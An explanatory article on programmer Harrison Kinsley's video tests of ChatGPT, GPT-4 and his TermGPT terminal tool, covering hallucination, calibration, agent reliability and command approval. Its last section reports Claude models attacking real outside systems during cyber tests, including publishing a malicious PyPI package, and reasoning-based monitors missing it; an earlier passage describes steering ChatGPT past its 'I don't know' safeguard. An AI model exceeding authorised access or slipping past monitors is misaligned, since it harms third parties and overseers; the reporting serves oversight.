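# Harrison Kinsley's video tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and language models with terminal access, 2022 to 2024

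## Who is Harrison Kinsley, and what did the videos set out to test?

Harrison Kinsley is a programmer who teaches Python programming, including machine learning, on the YouTube channel sentdex. Kinsley began testing ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released the chat service to the public on 30 November, and moved on in 2023 to GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI released that March. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT first ran on, are both large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They can answer questions and write code. Kinsley started by conversing with the chatbot, then built small programs on it, and later tested TermGPT, a program in which GPT-4 proposes commands for a computer and a person decides whether to run them.

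In an undated interview for the blog series *PyDev of the Week*, Kinsley reported having no formal education in computer science and a double major in philosophy and criminal justice. Kinsley had wanted to program since about age 12 but disliked it at each attempt ("Too tedious, too annoying, too confusing"), and by college was running a few online businesses and paying developers to do the programming. Kinsley then had an idea for tracking sentiment about stocks but had nobody to hire for it. A friend mentioned the Natural Language Toolkit, a Python library for processing text, and Kinsley learned Python by working through the library's free book. The project, Kinsley's first serious program and an early attempt to have a machine interpret human writing, became sentdex.com, named from "sentiment" and "index".

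The videos started as marketing for that site and soon outgrew it. The channel's own description, as listed by the tutorial publisher Real Python, offers Python "going further than just the basics" and includes machine learning, finance, robotics and game development. A companion website, pythonprogramming.net, has text versions of the lessons. Amazon, in an old, undated post for developers, reported over 125,000 subscribers and about 800 free tutorials. A machine learning series from 2016 ran to 72 videos, according to CourseDuck's *Machine Learning with Python by Sentdex*, and went from linear regression to neural networks. At the time of the interview, Kinsley was training a network to drive a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5, streaming the driving live and making the code public. He took the same approach in the language-model videos, building something in front of an audience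 and giving the code away.

Kinsley also wrote a textbook, *Neural Networks from Scratch*, with Daniel Kukieła, whom Bookbot lists as an author. Readers build a neural network without any machine learning library, starting with single neurons and moving on to layers, activation functions, the loss (a measure of error), and backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network so that its parameters can be adjusted. Each step is written first in plain Python and then with NumPy, the standard library for numerical work. According to the sales page, *Neural Networks from Scratch in Python Book*, readers need only school mathematics and basic Python. The page's first-person text describes doing badly at mathematics in school and learning the rest for free online. Kinsley's repository *nnfs_book*, under the name Sentdex, holds the code for each chapter. Kinsley therefore already knew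 how neural networks work when testing ChatGPT, and had learned this by experimenting.

### The videos and programs, in order

Some of these works carry no exact date. The release dates of the models and papers they depend on narrow it down.

- December 2022: "OpenAI's ChatGPT is a MASSIVE step forward in Generative AI", a video that tries out the new chatbot and what its back-and-forth format makes possible. A viewer's blog post, *Liked on YouTube*, preserves Kinsley's description of it.
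- December 2022 or 2023: ChatGPT-at-Home, a chatbot application that Kinsley asked ChatGPT to write. The introductory text survives in a copy of the code by info-int, in *ChatGPT-at-Home*, and the rough date comes from SourcePulse's *ChatGPT-at-Home*, an entry in a software index.
- Between March and about August 2023: "ChatGPT API in Python", a tutorial of 35 minutes on reaching ChatGPT through its API, the interface by which a program, and not a person typing in a chat window, sends requests to the model. Class Central's *ChatGPT API in Python* gives the chapters, which end with a small chat application. OpenAI had opened that API on 1 March, as Willison (2023) noted in *A simple Python wrapper for the ChatGPT API*, and the later limit follows from the age of the accompanying code in SourcePulse's *ChatGPT-API-Basics*.
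- Late March 2023 or after: "Sparks of AGI", an hour-long video that goes through OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a Microsoft paper on the same model, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with broad ability of roughly human level.) The bibliography in *Essays & Articles* dates the paper to March 2023, and Class Central's *Sparks of AGI* lists the video's chapters.
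- June and July 2023: TermGPT, with a video explaining it. The program tests whether GPT-4 can plan and carry out programming work through a terminal, a text window in which typed commands control a computer. Kinsley created the repository on 3 June and last changed it on 20 July, according to Ecosyste.ms' entry for the program.

This catalogue of the channel is incomplete and ends in July 2023. Kinsley's work with language models began before ChatGPT. SourcePulse also lists his examples for BLOOM, an openly available language model, and dates them a year earlier than the API code. He remained interested in open models. The first item on the wish list in the documentation for TermGPT, Sentdex's *Giving LLMs like GPT-4 the ability to plan and execute terminal commands*, is an open-source model that performs about as well as GPT-4 at this kind of work.

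Two searches found no transcript of any sentdex video, so there is no way to check in writing what Kinsley said on camera. The written sources are the description of the December 2022 video; chapter lists for the API tutorial and "Sparks of AGI", each under an overview by Class Central, not Kinsley; and the code and documentation for TermGPT and ChatGPT-at-Home. A chapter title such as "Hallucinations" shows that the subject came up, but not what Kinsley thought about it.

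### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

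where the bar means "given". During training the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next, and backpropagation then adjusts the parameters to make that token likelier. It is the machinery of Kinsley's book at an enormous scale.

Under the formula, the model retains nothing between requests, so a chatbot program has to send the earlier conversation with each new question. Kinsley's API tutorial covers this in a chapter headed "history".

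A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with another question. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT further, first on conversations that human trainers wrote as examples of the behavior it wanted, as the University of Sydney's *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills* explains. People then ranked the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the first model's parameters so that its outputs would score well with the reward model. The mathematics magazine Plus argues that this also helps with accuracy, because people presumably value truth and rank true answers higher.

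That holds only as far as the raters can tell. If a rater doesn't know the answer, a well-written falsehood and a well-written truth look alike, and the reward model learns to score both highly. The earlier stage of training has the same gap, because it rewards likely text, and a false sentence can be very likely. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 15%. If the software picks answers in proportion to those probabilities, about one in seven will name Sydney, just as fluently and confidently. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Andrew Ng, a prominent teacher of machine learning, suggested in *When Models are Confident — and Wrong* that models would mislead people less if they could moderate their confidence appropriately.

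Users ran into this within days of the launch. On 2 December 2022, the computational linguist Yoav Goldberg tweeted about a ChatGPT answer that people were sharing as a breakthrough, in one of several early tweets reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. ChatGPT had explained a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text, and the explanation was wrong. Kinsley wrote the same day that ChatGPT seemed to have "something like a factual confidence score" that determined whether the user got a real answer or a generic "I don't know". He wrote that context could shift this score, including text that the user had prompted ChatGPT to produce.

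The pattern Kinsley noticed doesn't require a separate score. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own replies. Once the conversation contains a confident paragraph, more confident text becomes more likely, whether or not the paragraph was true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote two days later that much of what users took for censorship was an effort to stop ChatGPT from making up facts. If that explains the generic refusals, Kinsley had found a way around a safeguard against hallucination, which wouldn't make the answers more accurate.

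### Text, and text that a computer runs

In December 2022, ChatGPT could only produce text, but users had it imitate a computer by typing commands and getting back what a terminal might print. In the same collection of tweets, Danny Postma reports asking ChatGPT to download a secret OpenAI repository that does not exist, and finding a message inside. ChatGPT had downloaded nothing and had only predicted what such a message would look like. Kinsley's description of the first ChatGPT video links to an "operating system example with the script writing to a file", which seems to be another simulation of this kind. A file in such a conversation exists only as long as the text about it stays consistent.

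Tool access changes this by having software carry out actions that a model requests. The model still produces only text, which a separate program reads and acts on. OpenAI added a standard form of this, called function calling, to its API on 13 June 2023, ten days after Kinsley created TermGPT. In *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, Willison described how a developer sends the model a list of available functions, the model returns a structured description of the one to call, the developer's code runs it, and the result goes back to the model so that it can continue. An agent is a model that works toward a goal through several such rounds, responding to the results. TermGPT pauses so that a person can review the proposed commands before any of them runs.

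Running a language model's output is riskier than reading it, because a wrong command that only wastes the reader's time in a chat window can delete a folder in a live terminal. But running it also makes some errors much easier to see. A script that calls an invented function stops with an error message, while an invented historical date reads just like a correct one. Coding is therefore a better test of a language model than general conversation, although a script can also run without an error message and do the wrong thing.

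### What one success can establish

Kinsley's videos are demonstrations. In them, he tests the models on a few chosen tasks, without a fixed task set, repeated trials or a success rate. A single success, such as GPT-4 writing a working program on camera, is enough to show that the model can do that task.

A single success gives little information about how often a model succeeds at a task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then after n successes in n attempts a tester can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that p is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 5% after one success, 37% after three and 74% after ten. To conclude with the same confidence that the model succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 straight successes on the same task.

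Selecting which attempts to show weakens even this. A model that succeeds one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, and one success is enough to make a video. Nothing in the written record suggests that Kinsley discarded failures, but viewers of an edited video cannot count the attempts. Similarly, one failure on camera shows that a model is not perfectly reliable, but not how often it fails.

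The choice of tasks also matters. The sales page for Kinsley's textbook says that deep learning tutorials solve an already solved problem, on a simple dataset, with a network known to work on it, and that learners then fail when they try something new. A language model can look good for a similar reason. Small chat applications and beginners' scripts are common on the web, so the training text probably contains many similar programs, and success at writing them is weak evidence that the model can write a program nobody has written before.

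Measuring a success rate would require a list of tasks fixed in advance, a rule for what counts as success, many runs of each task, and a record of the exact model and prompt (the text given to the model, including any standing instructions). The model is the hardest of these to keep constant. Bubeck and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, so anyone who watched "Sparks of AGI" and typed the paper's prompts into the public GPT-4 was testing a different model.

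Publishing code partly fixes this, because other people can run it on their own tasks. Kinsley had said in the *PyDev of the Week* interview that putting work online brings in tips and corrections and is "basically a form of peer review". Such feedback works well for finding bugs in a tutorial, but it is less useful for estimating how often a program fails, since people who report a failure rarely mention how many times the program worked.

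## What could ChatGPT and GPT-4 do in Kinsley's videos, and where did they fail?

In the description of the December 2022 video, preserved in *Liked on YouTube*, Kinsley credited ChatGPT's back-and-forth structure with "many complex capabilities". A user whose script fails can paste in the error message, and the model bases its next answer on the script, the error and the original request. With earlier models, users usually had to put that text together themselves.

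The operating-system example, with the script that writes to a file, was a Twitter post. Its post number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to the evening of 7 December 2022 (UTC). By then, getting ChatGPT to imitate a computer was already a popular trick.

### The imitated operating system

The best-known version came from Jonas Degrave, who described it on the blog Engraved and credited the idea to Frederic Besse. Degrave told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. In response to ordinary commands, ChatGPT created a file of jokes and displayed its contents. It also gave the correct output for a short Python program that computes the first ten prime numbers.

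The timing shows that ChatGPT hadn't run the program. Degrave's inefficient code took 30 seconds on a real computer, but ChatGPT answered in about 10. The first ten primes appear in many texts, so the model only had to recognize what the code was for and write out the list.

The imaginary computer also appeared to have an internet connection. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) reported that it could apparently reach the BBC's website. It also gave 1.12.1 as the current version of PyTorch, a machine learning library. That version dated from August 2022, and PyTorch 1.13 had come out in October, so a live lookup would have returned a newer number. Degrave was surprised that the number was so recent, because ChatGPT's training data supposedly ended in September 2021. The training data may have included some later text, or the model may have guessed the next numbers in a regular series. Degrave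 then had the imaginary computer visit ChatGPT's own web address and exchange messages with the chatbot it found there. Willison's *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* (2022) described the replies as hallucinated.

In another user's session, on 4 December, the imitation succeeded at one task and failed at another. The user stored a small program that printed "ho ho", used a command to replace every "h" in the code with "g", and ran the result. ChatGPT correctly printed "go go", although this exact sequence is unlikely to have been in its training data. But when the user asked for the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain the digit 1, ChatGPT listed only 11, 17 and 21, leaving out eight others.

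The same user then put the letters A, X, T and H into four files named a, b, c and d. ChatGPT displayed the letters correctly in sorted order. When the user asked for the files again in another order, with some repeated, it confused the files' contents with their names and printed a B, a C and a D. When the user asked it to sort that output, it sorted the incorrect letters. A real computer would have read the files again, but ChatGPT had only the text of the conversation, which now included the mistake.

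If the script "ran" inside the chat, Kinsley's example must have worked the same way. To make a real file, Kinsley would have had to copy the script to a real computer and run it there, and that computer would have written the file.

The best way to tell a real terminal from an imitation is to run a command whose result is hard to guess. One good choice is a checksum, a long number computed from the exact contents of a file, because changing one letter of the file changes nearly all of the number. A real terminal always gets it right, while a model imitating one will almost certainly get it wrong. Writing a sentence to a file and reading it back is a much weaker test, since the model only has to copy text from a few lines earlier.

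### Programs by ChatGPT and programs built on it

ChatGPT-at-Home, the chatbot application that ChatGPT wrote for Kinsley, is better evidence of coding ability, because the code is public and a real computer can run it. The code in info-int's copy is a little over half Python, and the rest is HTML. That fits the usual design, in which an HTML page collects the user's message and a Python program passes it to a language model and returns the reply.

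ChatGPT wrote the application around the language model, but not the model itself. The copy, called ChatOPT, uses OPT, a family of models that Meta released in May 2022. Meta had trained OPT to continue text, not to follow instructions, so ChatOPT would have been much worse at conversation than ChatGPT. OPT is newer than the stated end of ChatGPT's training data, so a person probably chose the model, either Kinsley or whoever made ChatOPT.

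A person also had to make the request, install the libraries, download the model and find a computer that could run it. Kinsley doesn't say in his short introduction to the program how many rounds of fixes the code needed. This matters because code that works on the first attempt is much stronger evidence of programming ability than code that works after ten rounds of error messages.

In his next projects, Kinsley used the model as part of the program. The chat application in the API tutorial uses Gradio, a Python library for simple web interfaces, according to Class Central. GPT-Journey, a game with text and images, uses GPT-3.5 to tell a story in which the player chooses what happens next. Kinsley also used GPT-3.5 to help write the game.

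A game like this has to send the story so far with each request, just as any chatbot program has to send the earlier conversation. The standard method for GPT-3.5, shown in a tutorial by the communications company Twilio, is to keep a list of messages, each labeled with who wrote it, and add the user's latest message and the model's reply at every turn.

This is simple, but each request is longer than the last. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the twentieth request contains about 4,000, and the twenty requests total 42,000 (200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20)). The first GPT-3.5 model in the API could handle 4,096 tokens at a time, including its reply. In a longer game, the program has to drop or summarize the early turns, and the model may then bring back a character who died in the first scene.

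The program also has to turn the choices in the model's reply into buttons. Suppose the prompt asks for a paragraph of story followed by choices labeled "Option 1:", "Option 2:" and so on, and the program searches for those labels. If the model writes "1)" or weaves the choices into a sentence, the search finds nothing and the player can't continue. If the program saves the faulty reply in the history, the model is also more likely to repeat the wrong format.

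Even a low rate of such errors matters in a long game. A model that follows the format 98% of the time has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of getting through twenty turns without a mistake. The usual remedy is to check each reply before showing it and ask the model again if the labels are missing. Ordinary code can do this reliably, but checking whether the story still makes sense is much harder.

### GPT-4's results on code and arithmetic

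In the "Sparks of AGI" video, Kinsley covered other people's tests, from OpenAI's technical report and the Microsoft paper by Bubeck and colleagues. Class Central's chapter list for the video includes programming, exams, spatial awareness, planning and hallucinations.

To test programming, the Microsoft team used 100 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. They chose problems posted after GPT-4's training data was collected, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. A solution counted only if it passed all of LeetCode's tests. OpenAI ran its own LeetCode test with 166 problems and also tried GPT-3.5.

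| Difficulty | Early GPT-4 (Microsoft) | LeetCode's human users (Microsoft) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68% | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| Medium | 40% | 38% | 26% | 10% |
| Hard | 11% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| All | 38% | 38% | 33% | 12% |

The two GPT-4 columns cover different problems and different versions of the model, so they shouldn't match exactly, but in both, GPT-4 solved most of the easy problems on the first attempt and few of the hard ones. When the Microsoft team allowed five attempts, its overall score rose from 38% to 53%.

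GPT-4's arithmetic results were much stranger. The Microsoft team asked it for the value of expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. GPT-4 was right 58% of the time with numbers from 0 to 9, 16% of the time with numbers from 10 to 19, and never with numbers from 99 to 199. But when the prompt told it to write down the intermediate steps, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

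The way a model produces text explains most of this. If it answers immediately, it has to write the first digit of the total before it has written either product, and it can't change that digit later. If it writes "28" and "64" first, those numbers become part of the text, and it only has to add them. The Microsoft team treated such mistakes as a failure of planning and found similar errors in writing tasks where the end of a text constrains the beginning.

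GPT-4 could solve some interview problems that defeat most programmers but could also fail at sums a child can do. A tester who tried only one of these tasks would have badly misjudged GPT-4's ability at the other.

### Hallucination and confidence

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, which used questions designed to trip models up. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't publish the questions, and users can't infer from these scores how often ordinary answers are wrong.

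The technical report also has a result relevant to Kinsley's idea, from 2 December 2022, that ChatGPT had something like a factual confidence score. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to its answers with how often they were right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. GPT-4's probabilities were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points before the training that turned it into an assistant, and by 7.4 points afterwards.

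Kinsley was therefore partly right. A model's probabilities can contain a good deal of information about whether an answer is true, even though there is no separate score for this. But users of the chat service saw only the words. The training that made GPT-4 more helpful also made its probabilities less trustworthy, though it also made the model better at rejecting popular misconceptions.

### How much the Microsoft paper proved

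Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Much of their evidence was less systematic than the LeetCode test. For example, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. They repeated the request three times over a month while OpenAI was still improving the model, and the drawings got better. In a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, one person moves a file in a shared folder without telling another. GPT-4 correctly said that the second person would look for the file in its original location.

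Critics objected that the researchers had picked striking examples and that outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same early version of GPT-4. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times in May 2023 that the paper was an example of companies using the format of research for public relations. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

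The objection is strong against the unicorn and the shared folder, since a reader can't tell how many similar requests failed. It is much weaker against the LeetCode result, which used a fixed set of problems and roughly agrees with OpenAI's own test. It also doesn't explain why the paper includes the arithmetic failures, which a team looking only for flattering examples would have left out. But even if every result is right, the larger conclusion depends on what counts as general intelligence, and someone who thinks it requires reliable planning could accept all of the paper's evidence and still reject the claim in its title.

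Kinsley's dated written comments don't show which side he took on the paper, because they are from December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, and are about conversation and factual confidence.

### What has changed since

The coding results are now badly out of date. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 had a rating of 392 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, which put it in the bottom 5% of participants. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so users no longer have to ask for the step-by-step method that corrected GPT-4's arithmetic.

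Progress on hallucination has been less even. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered slightly fewer correctly (22%) but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52% instead of guessing.

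OpenAI's researchers argued that most tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess, since saying "I don't know" also earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. In December 2022, Kinsley had treated the generic "I don't know" as something to get around by changing the context. On this argument, it is often the better answer when the model really doesn't know.

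Most systems now handle calculation by having the model write code that an outside program runs, according to *Can LLMs Be Computers*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum. The post also describes an experiment in which the company Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language, into a language model's parameters. That model carries out a program's instructions one by one, whereas ChatGPT could only guess what a program would print when it imitated a computer in 2022.

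## What happened when Kinsley let GPT-4 run terminal commands?

In TermGPT, which Kinsley published in June 2023, GPT-4 wrote commands that ran on the user's own computer. The output was therefore real, rather than GPT-4's imitation of a computer, and a wrong command could do real damage.

Sentdex's *TermGPT* (2023) is a small program of 21.5 kilobytes, most of it a notebook, which is a document that mixes code with explanations of how the code works.

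### From request to execution

The user starts TermGPT and types a programming request. The program then prompts GPT-4 for a series of terminal commands to fulfill it. Kinsley writes in the TermGPT documentation that these commands can read files and websites, write code and run it. The program stores the proposed commands in a list and shows them in bold red text, and the user decides whether to run them.

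Kinsley also mentions starting "prompts", presumably standing text sent to GPT-4 with the request. This text has to make the model reply with commands alone, because a chat model normally adds explanation, which a terminal would try to run too. The usual method is to state the rule and add an example or two of a request with a correct reply.

Here is an invented example. A user asks TermGPT for a bar chart of monthly sales from a file called sales.csv, and GPT-4 proposes three commands:

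1. `pip install pandas matplotlib`, which installs two Python libraries
2. a longer command that writes a script called chart.py
3. `python3 chart.py`, which runs the script

The user reads the red text and agrees. The first two commands work, but the third stops with an error because the script looks for a column called "month" and the column in the file is called "date". GPT-4 had to guess the column name because it had never seen the file.

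Kinsley doesn't describe any step that sends this error message back to GPT-4. By his account, GPT-4 writes the whole list before TermGPT runs anything. To repair the chart, the user would have to make a new request and include the error message. TermGPT is therefore not quite an agent, and it seems to lack the return step that Willison described in OpenAI's function calling.

A TermGPT flag that Kinsley mentions fits this reading. Adding `--r` and a file name apparently tells the program to include that file in the request. With sales.csv included, GPT-4 would have known the column names. If GPT-4 could see the output of its commands, it could have looked at the file itself, and the flag would be much less necessary. Websites are harder to handle in this design because GPT-4 has to write the script that downloads a page and extracts the prices before it has seen the page.

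Kinsley demonstrated TermGPT on some tasks in the accompanying video. The documentation doesn't list them, and it has no failures, repairs or success rate.

### An earlier attempt that failed more openly

The written record of failures is much better for *Alice* (2022), another program that connected ChatGPT to a real terminal. The programmer greshake created it on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI didn't yet offer an API for ChatGPT, so the published code didn't work without changes.

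Alice was designed as a loop. ChatGPT proposed one or more commands, which the user could accept, skip or deny. The program ran the accepted commands and sent back their output, any error messages and a numeric status code showing whether each command had succeeded. ChatGPT could then propose more commands or summarize the result in plain language. With the sales chart, it would have received the message about the missing column and could have corrected the script.

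In practice, greshake reported, ChatGPT "only very rarely" followed one plan with another when something failed or information was missing. It also added explanations that spoiled the commands, and its replies repeatedly stated that it had no access to a computer. greshake suggested asking Alice to check whether a file existed and delete it, but said it was "not very successful" at tasks with many steps.

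ChatGPT also invented terminal output, as it had when users asked it to imitate a computer. Once a real terminal is connected, invented output is useless at best, and at worst the model bases its next command on it.

Sending results back to the model is therefore useful only if the model uses them well. GPT-4 was stronger than the model behind Alice, and its plans were probably better, but TermGPT, as Kinsley describes it, gave GPT-4 no chance to fix them.

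### How errors accumulate

Small error rates add up over a long plan, as they do in a long game of GPT-Journey. If ten steps each succeed independently 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of TermGPT.

The steps of a real plan are rarely independent. If GPT-4 misunderstands the request, all ten commands may be wrong for the same reason. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time could therefore all succeed in anywhere from 50% of attempts, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, to 95%, if they always fail together.

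In theory, feedback greatly improves the odds. Suppose the steps are again independent, and the model gets a second try at any step that ends in an error message, with the same 95% chance of success. If every failure produces a message, the ten-step plan succeeds about 98% of the time. If only half of the failures do, the rate is about 77%.

Programs often fail without an error message. Suppose the column in sales.csv is called "month" after all and contains month names. When pandas groups the sales by month, it sorts the names alphabetically by default, so the chart begins with April and August. The script runs without an error, and only a person who looks at the chart will notice that the months are out of order.

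### Longer tasks in 2026

Agents now run loops like Alice's with much better models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

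The 27 hours measure the difficulty of the task. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives each model tools, lets it work through many steps, and runs it six times on each task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A program that plans everything in advance would fail at this even with a 2026 model, because each fix depends on the result of the one before.

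Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for commands that run on someone's computer. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, which is another form of the ten-step calculation, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes (27 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5). METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

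Actual failures are less evenly spread across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So retrying a failed task often doesn't help, and the calculation above is probably too optimistic about the second try.

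The exact horizons are also uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

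Models did worse when METR's tasks called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A terminal can't help much with this kind of work because it doesn't return an error when a research idea is poor.

### What the approval step can and can't catch

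The approval step can stop a bad plan before it does any damage, though it doesn't improve GPT-4's plans. A user who knows the terminal will probably spot a command that deletes a folder or uploads a private file. greshake likewise told users of Alice to check all commands and their output.

People who can't write terminal commands gain the most from a program that writes them, but they are also the least able to check them. When beginners approve GPT-4's list of commands, they are mostly trusting GPT-4.

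Experienced programmers can also miss the danger in a harmless-looking command such as `python3 chart.py`, because its effect depends entirely on the script. The user can read a ten-line script in the command that creates it, but most people will skim one with 300 lines, and a single line can overwrite sales.csv with an empty file.

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't contain enough information to judge it. `pip install` downloads other people's code, and the reviewer sees only the name of the package. `rm -r "$OLD"/*` deletes the contents of the folder named in the variable OLD, which may be what the user wants. But if OLD is empty, the command tries to delete everything from the top of the file system down.

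In Kinsley's description, the user approves or rejects the whole list of commands. Someone who doubts one command out of ten has to run all ten or none, whereas Alice's design let the user skip one. But people who are asked about every command tend to stop reading them after approving fifty harmless ones in a row.

It is also sensible to run the commands on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only copies of the files the task needs. A mistake the reviewer misses can then ruin only the copies. Cutting off the machine's internet access makes it safer still, but `pip install` can no longer download anything.

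### Kinsley's plans for the program

The first of Kinsley's two plans for TermGPT was an open-source model to match GPT-4. He doesn't say why he wanted one, but an open model can run on the user's own computer, so users wouldn't have to send the contents of private files to OpenAI. It also stays the same until the user replaces it, while a company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API.

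His other plan was to replace flags such as `--r` with plain language. The user would describe the task, and the model would first decide whether it needed to read any files. This would be more convenient and would have prevented the error with sales.csv without any effort from the user.

Letting the model choose which files to include would also take that decision away from the user, who now makes it with the flag. The program could send a file to OpenAI before the red list appears, giving the user no chance to object. For example, Kinsley has TermGPT users store their OpenAI key, which works like a password, in a file called .env, and a model looking for useful files might well open it. The simplest remedy would be for the program to ask for approval before reading files as well as before running commands.

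Both plans were still on the list after Kinsley last changed the program in July 2023. He doesn't say in the documentation how reliable he thought such programs were. He wanted an open model to match GPT-4, so he presumably found GPT-4 good enough to be worth matching, but that doesn't mean he trusted it to run commands without a person checking them.

### When no person approves the commands

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

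A statement in a prompt can affect what a model tries to do, even though it can't close a connection. None of these prompts stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

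Cutting off the internet isn't always possible, since some tasks need it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

In the four tests, the models alternated between reasoning and acting for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without a person approving their commands. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which `pip install` gets its packages, and published a malicious package there. A person approving each command would have had a good chance of stopping this, since an exercise without internet access shouldn't involve opening accounts on public websites. But hardly anyone could read 34 hours of commands carefully enough. Fifteen systems installed the package,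 and a person approving the installation on one of them might have seen only the package's name.

Developers therefore also use software to monitor agents. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor that blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have stopped two of them, and newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

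Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. The missed incident is still a good reason to show reviewers the commands themselves, as TermGPT does. A model's explanation can make a harmful command seem reasonable, but the computer will run the command even if the explanation is false.
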